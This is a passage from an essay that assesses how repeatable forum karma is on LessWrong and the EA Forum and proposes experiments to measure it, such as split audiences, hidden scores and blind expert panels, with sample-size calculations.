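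Authors may know something about their best work that reviewers miss. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, another machine learning conference, with the citations those papers had received by November 2024. Papers that authors ranked high had significantly more citations than those they ranked low. Papers with high review scores did not have significantly more citations than those with low scores, whether the scores were given before or after the authors replied. Among rejected papers, those that authors ranked high averaged about 90 GitHub stars, compared with 33 for those they ranked low.

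Authors might have promoted their favourites more, which would raise both counts. They posted their favourites and their other papers online at similar times, so a head start doesn't explain the difference. But authors' rankings can't replace a committee, because they compare only papers by the same author.

Physics offers a more encouraging example of expert selection. *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (Antonoyiannakis, 2021) compares how well highlights in eight outlets predicted citations to papers in *Physical Review Letters*. Viewpoints, which are commentaries in the magazine *Physics*, best predicted citations up to seven years later, followed by research highlights in *Nature*. The more thoroughly an outlet vetted its choices, the better they predicted citations. Highlights also bring a paper more readers, and the most carefully vetted ones may be the most visible,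 but the pattern suggests that extra scrutiny can help identify exceptional work.

Karma has a mixed record at identifying the very best posts. LessWrong's leading nominees for 2022 were all popular, but more than half of the leaders in the EA Forum's Decade Review were missing from that forum's top posts by karma. A reader looking for the best few posts of a year could reasonably use high karma to make a shortlist, but would miss a lot of good posts by relying on it alone. The evidence favours neither conference highlights nor karma for this job. It gives more support to a slower second look by people who have read the work closely. The LessWrong Review tries to provide this, although nobody has checked its winners against an independent measure.

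## How could a forum measure its own consistency?

LessWrong could measure how repeatable karma is by having two halves of its membership vote on the same posts, with neither half seeing the other's votes. Three other designs would be easier or would answer a narrower question, but each leaves out part of the error. The figures comparing the designs below are new calculations from the same four-part model as before.

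### Splitting the audience

The closest equivalent of the NeurIPS experiment would work like this:

1. The site pairs members who have similar voting power and activity, then randomly puts one of each pair in half A and the other in half B. Without the pairing, several members with 13-point strong votes could land on the same side.
2. For a fixed period, such as three months, members see only the votes of their own half, and the home page ranks posts by those votes. New members and logged-out readers get a side too.
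3. Thirty days after each post appears, the site records its two scores.
4. The site calculates the correlation between the two scores across posts, and how much the two top quarters overlap.
5. At the end, it merges the votes so that authors keep all their karma.

Each half needs its own ranking because sorting by popularity can magnify small early differences, as in the Lerman and Hogg experiment that Glenski and Weninger describe. If both halves shared a home page, a post with a lucky start would be prominent in both, and popularity due to luck would look like merit.

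This design would detect individual error, herding and luck in finding early readers, but not shared taste.

Some chance events would also affect both halves. A comment from one reader who happens to notice a flaw could lower the post's score in both, even though nobody might have noticed the flaw in a true rerun. A link from a popular newsletter would likewise send readers to both halves. Separate comment threads would keep comments in one half from affecting the other, but they would split every conversation for months, which members probably wouldn't accept. The moderators would also have to suspend the curation email or choose posts separately for each half.

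Alternative interfaces to the site could also cause leaks. *Open Thread—Jan 2022* (2022), which announced an earlier voting experiment on LessWrong, warned that clients such as GreaterWrong could display and cast only overall votes. If the audience were split, a curious member might be able to look up the combined score through one of these interfaces.

Leaks inflate the agreement between the halves, but each half has only half the voters, which biases the agreement downward. In the earlier example, each post had 20 equally weighted voters and a cascade error of 0.5, half as large as the lasting differences between posts.

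| Measurement | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two true reruns with 20 voters each | 0.57 |
| Split audience, 10 voters per half, no leaks | 0.50 |
| Split audience, half of the cascade error leaks | 0.63 |
| Random split of votes already cast | 0.75 |

The Spearman–Brown formula can adjust for the smaller number of voters, but it would raise the 0.50 to 0.67, which is too high because extra voters don't reduce cascade error. Without leaks, the true figure should lie between 0.50 and 0.67.

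### Splitting the votes already cast

LessWrong could also analyse its existing records. A program would randomly split each old post's votes into two groups, total each group, and calculate the correlation between the two totals across posts. It could repeat this 1,000 times and average the correlations. Members wouldn't notice, and the analysis would probably take a developer days rather than months.

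The drawback is that everyone in both piles saw the same running score and saw the post in the same place on the home page. Any cascade error therefore affects both totals and counts as agreement. In the example, this design gives a consistency of 0.75, or 0.86 after adjusting for the smaller piles, when the true value is 0.57.

Audience size would exaggerate the agreement further. A post with 200 votes would have about 100 in each pile, and a post with 10 would have about 5. Even if every vote were a thoughtless upvote, each post's totals in the two piles would be close, because both depend on how many people voted. Comparing the average vote as well as the total would show how much of the agreement reflected voters' opinions of the posts.

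The result would still give an upper limit on karma's consistency, because including the missing cascade error could only lower the correlation. If the adjusted correlation came out below the 0.55 that NeurIPS measured in 2014, karma would almost certainly be noisier than those committees, but a result above 0.55 would leave the question open.

Only the site's staff could do this, since individual votes are private. In *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review*, the organisers said they could see how many points each member had spent but not on which posts, and that they planned to compare groups of voters while keeping everyone anonymous. A similar rule would suit karma. The program could report only the final correlation, because publishing the total from each half of the voters on a post with three voters might reveal how one of them voted.

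### Random votes and hidden scores

To isolate herding, a forum could copy the method of Muchnik and colleagues and randomly give new posts a false upvote, a false downvote or no vote. After a month, it would subtract the false votes and compare the groups' average scores. The difference would show how much an early vote influences later ones, but not how much scores vary for other reasons, such as who is online.

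One EA Forum member suggested a more precise version for comments. For a short time after a comment appeared, some readers would see its real score, some would see a score 3 points too high, and others would see one 3 points too low. All three groups would be judging the same comments, so differences in quality between comments couldn't obscure the result. A commenter on *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* proposed adding random noise to displayed scores and checking whose votes followed the noise. The commenter argued that members might think harder before voting with the crowd if doing so risked raising their "sheep score".

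These designs deceive readers, who assume that a displayed vote reflects somebody's opinion. Muchnik and colleagues used comments from people whom Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* calls "normal, unwitting users". gwern defended the planted comments on LessWrong by arguing that the authors were volunteers, that a coin flip had no expected effect on their karma, and that people already meet many other nudges.

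That defence applies better to the authors than to the readers, who had not volunteered. The expected effect is also zero only if praise and criticism have equal and opposite effects, a condition gwern mentioned. On the news site, only false upvotes had a lasting effect, so planting equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes would have inflated scores overall.

A forum could ask users for consent, and LessWrong and the EA Forum have both run tests fairly openly. In 2022, the LessWrong team tested letting people vote on comments along several separate axes. It announced the experiment in the thread where it took place and asked users what they thought. The EA Forum has a page that lists its A/B tests, which randomly show people different versions of a feature. Users can see which group they are in and change it, with a warning that their data may then be excluded from some experiments.

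An override works well for testing a progress bar, but a member of a split audience could use it to look at the other half's scores. Letting members opt out for the whole period would be safer. If the forum announces false votes in advance, readers will trust all scores less, and the test will probably find less herding than usual.

The site could test for cascade error without giving users false information by splitting its audience in two and hiding the scores of a random half of new posts for the first day or two. If the two halves of the audience agreed more about the posts with hidden scores, the visible score must have been causing cascade error. In the example, removing all cascade error would raise the correlation between halves from 0.50 to 0.67. The actual gain would be smaller, because early votes would still determine a post's place on the home page. Detecting even the full gain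 would take about 235 posts with hidden scores and 235 with visible ones.

### Two blind panels

None of these designs can show whether karma rewards the right posts. To test that, a forum could compare karma with the judgments of alignment researchers who don't know the posts' scores.

The organisers would pick posts at random, including ones that few people had read, and remove the author's name, the karma and the comments. They would divide the researchers into two panels at random. Four members of each panel would independently rate how much each post contributes to alignment research. Raters who had already read a post would have to say so, since they might remember how popular it was. Rating posts on the day they appear would reduce this problem.

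The forum can use the correlation between the panels to correct for their noise when comparing their ratings with karma. Suppose the panels' averages correlate at 0.55, like the NeurIPS committees'. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all eight raters then has a consistency of 2 × 0.55 / 1.55, or 0.71. If karma's correlation with that average is 0.50, its correlation with the average of infinitely many such panels would be 0.50 / √0.71, or about 0.59. The gap between 0.59 and 1 comes from noise in karma and from differences in taste between the panelists and the voters. This comparison wouldn't detect a preference that both groups share, so it might be worth adding a third panel of machine learning researchers from outside the alignment community.

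The LessWrong Review already provides a later judgment to compare with karma, but its voters know who wrote each post and may remember its score. Written reviews also come from a small group; according to *2018 Review*, 39 users wrote all 120 that year.

Experts may disagree even more than conference reviewers do. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers, including Jaime Sevilla and Ozzie Gooen, each spent one or two hours estimating the relative value of 15 very different documents, using an app that showed two at a time and combined the answers. Their estimates varied a lot, and the same researcher could give inconsistent answers to similar comparisons posed in different ways. This is a good reason to have several raters per post, although blog posts about alignment are more alike than those documents were, and the raters had only four to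 eight minutes per document.

The cost is mostly researchers' time. Eight ratings for each of 65 posts would be 520 ratings, or 390 hours at 45 minutes each.

### How many posts would a test need?

If karma's true consistency were 0.75, a split audience would need only about 65 posts to show that it was higher than 0.55. The standard method converts each correlation r with Fisher's formula, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which makes the sampling error nearly the same size for every correlation. The number of posts needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level is

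n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z₁ − z₀))²

where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the 80% chance. A correlation of 0.75 gives z = 0.973 and 0.55 gives 0.618, so n is 3 + (2.80 / 0.355)², or about 65. Smaller differences need many more posts.

| True correlation between halves | Posts needed to distinguish it from 0.55 |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 125 |
| 0.45 | 440 |
| 0.65 | 320 |
| 0.75 | 65 |

The calculation treats the NeurIPS figure as exact, but that figure comes from only 166 papers. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the 65 to about 105. Karma has a long tail, so the analysis should use logarithms or ranks to stop one very popular post from dominating. The posts also share voters, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases.

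Comparing flip rates takes a much larger sample than comparing correlations. A correlation of 0.75 implies that 36% of one half's top quarter would be missing from the other's, compared with 49% for a correlation of 0.55. Telling these rates apart with the same power takes about 280 posts, because only the 70 in each top quarter count directly, and each counts only as present on or absent from the other list. A correlation also uses how far each post was from the cutoff.

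LessWrong should have enough posts. It had 4,826 in 2024, or about 93 a week, so collecting even 280 would take about three weeks. A comparison with NeurIPS should mainly use posts about alignment with at least 20 voters, which would accumulate more slowly, but three months might well be enough.

### Tools that already hide scores

LessWrong's AntiKibitzer began as a browser script by a member worried about bias from seeing authors' names and scores. The member soon reported having mistaken some other people's comments for Yudkowsky's, and having seen good arguments from users they had been too quick to dismiss as trolls. The site later added the tool to its preferences. It seems not to have survived the move to new software, but its author wrote another script that worked with the new site in May 2020. GreaterWrong has a built-in version, which replaces names with letters so readers can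 still follow who is replying to whom.

These tools can't measure herding as they stand, because the people who install them are unusual, the site doesn't record which votes were blind, and sorting comments by karma reveals their approximate scores. One early user asked for a script to log their votes with and without the tool, along with each comment's score at the time. Anyone could turn that into a small experiment by switching the tool on for randomly chosen days.

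Members have been less keen on rules that would make blind voting normal. When someone suggested counting votes at half strength unless the voter had hidden names and scores, several replies called the idea annoying or unfair. Another reader hid scores when they first joined LessWrong, lost much of their motivation to read, and turned scores back on about a week later. A long test with hidden scores might also change how much people read.

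Users still ask for blinding. *metachirality's Shortform* asked for a setting that hides votes and reactions and shuffles the comments. One reply objected that some conformity is good, because votes encourage people to write clearly and avoid attacking each other. *Lauren Maria's Shortform* complained that comment votes let people disagree without giving a reason. Another user wanted to keep the votes because they bring helpful comments to the top of long threads.

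One EA Forum member asked for a way to hide authors' names, and suggested that the team randomly hide them for some users and compare the resulting karma. The forum has let authors hide the karma of all comments under their own posts. A developer described this feature as an experiment that the team kept fairly hidden, and warned that it might have stopped working. The team had decided against hiding karma from only some people in a thread, because those people would miss important social context.

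Another EA Forum member pointed to Reddit's "contest mode", which hides scores and shuffles comments. On one large subreddit, the top comment had typically appeared about four and a half minutes after the post. When moderators used contest mode for the first hour, the typical delay rose to about eleven minutes, and the top comment was nearly twice as long. The comparison was before-and-after, not randomised, but it suggests that early comments had reached the top partly because they were early.

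When TurnTrout proposed hiding karma for a comment's first hour, one participant asked why LessWrong didn't simply run an A/B test. Someone who appears to work on the site replied that they had spent hundreds of hours on such tests and had "basically never learned anything useful from them". LessWrong's developers had argued in an earlier discussion that social features don't really work when only half the users have them.

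Both objections apply more strongly to ordinary product tests than to a split audience. Product tests often look for small changes in how much people use a site, while splitting the audience gives the forum two scores to compare for each post. Both halves would also have the same features. But people in different halves would see different scores while talking to each other, and a comment such as "why is this only at 23?" would confuse half of its readers.

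The participant who had described rescuing unfairly downvoted posts eventually supported hiding early scores on comments, but not on posts or short-form "quick takes", where early downvotes reduce visibility more. They also suggested collapsing a comment only after at least two people had downvoted it, so that one strong vote couldn't hide it. Since most alignment research on the site appears in posts, hiding scores only on comments would do little to reduce cascade error in the karma of that research.
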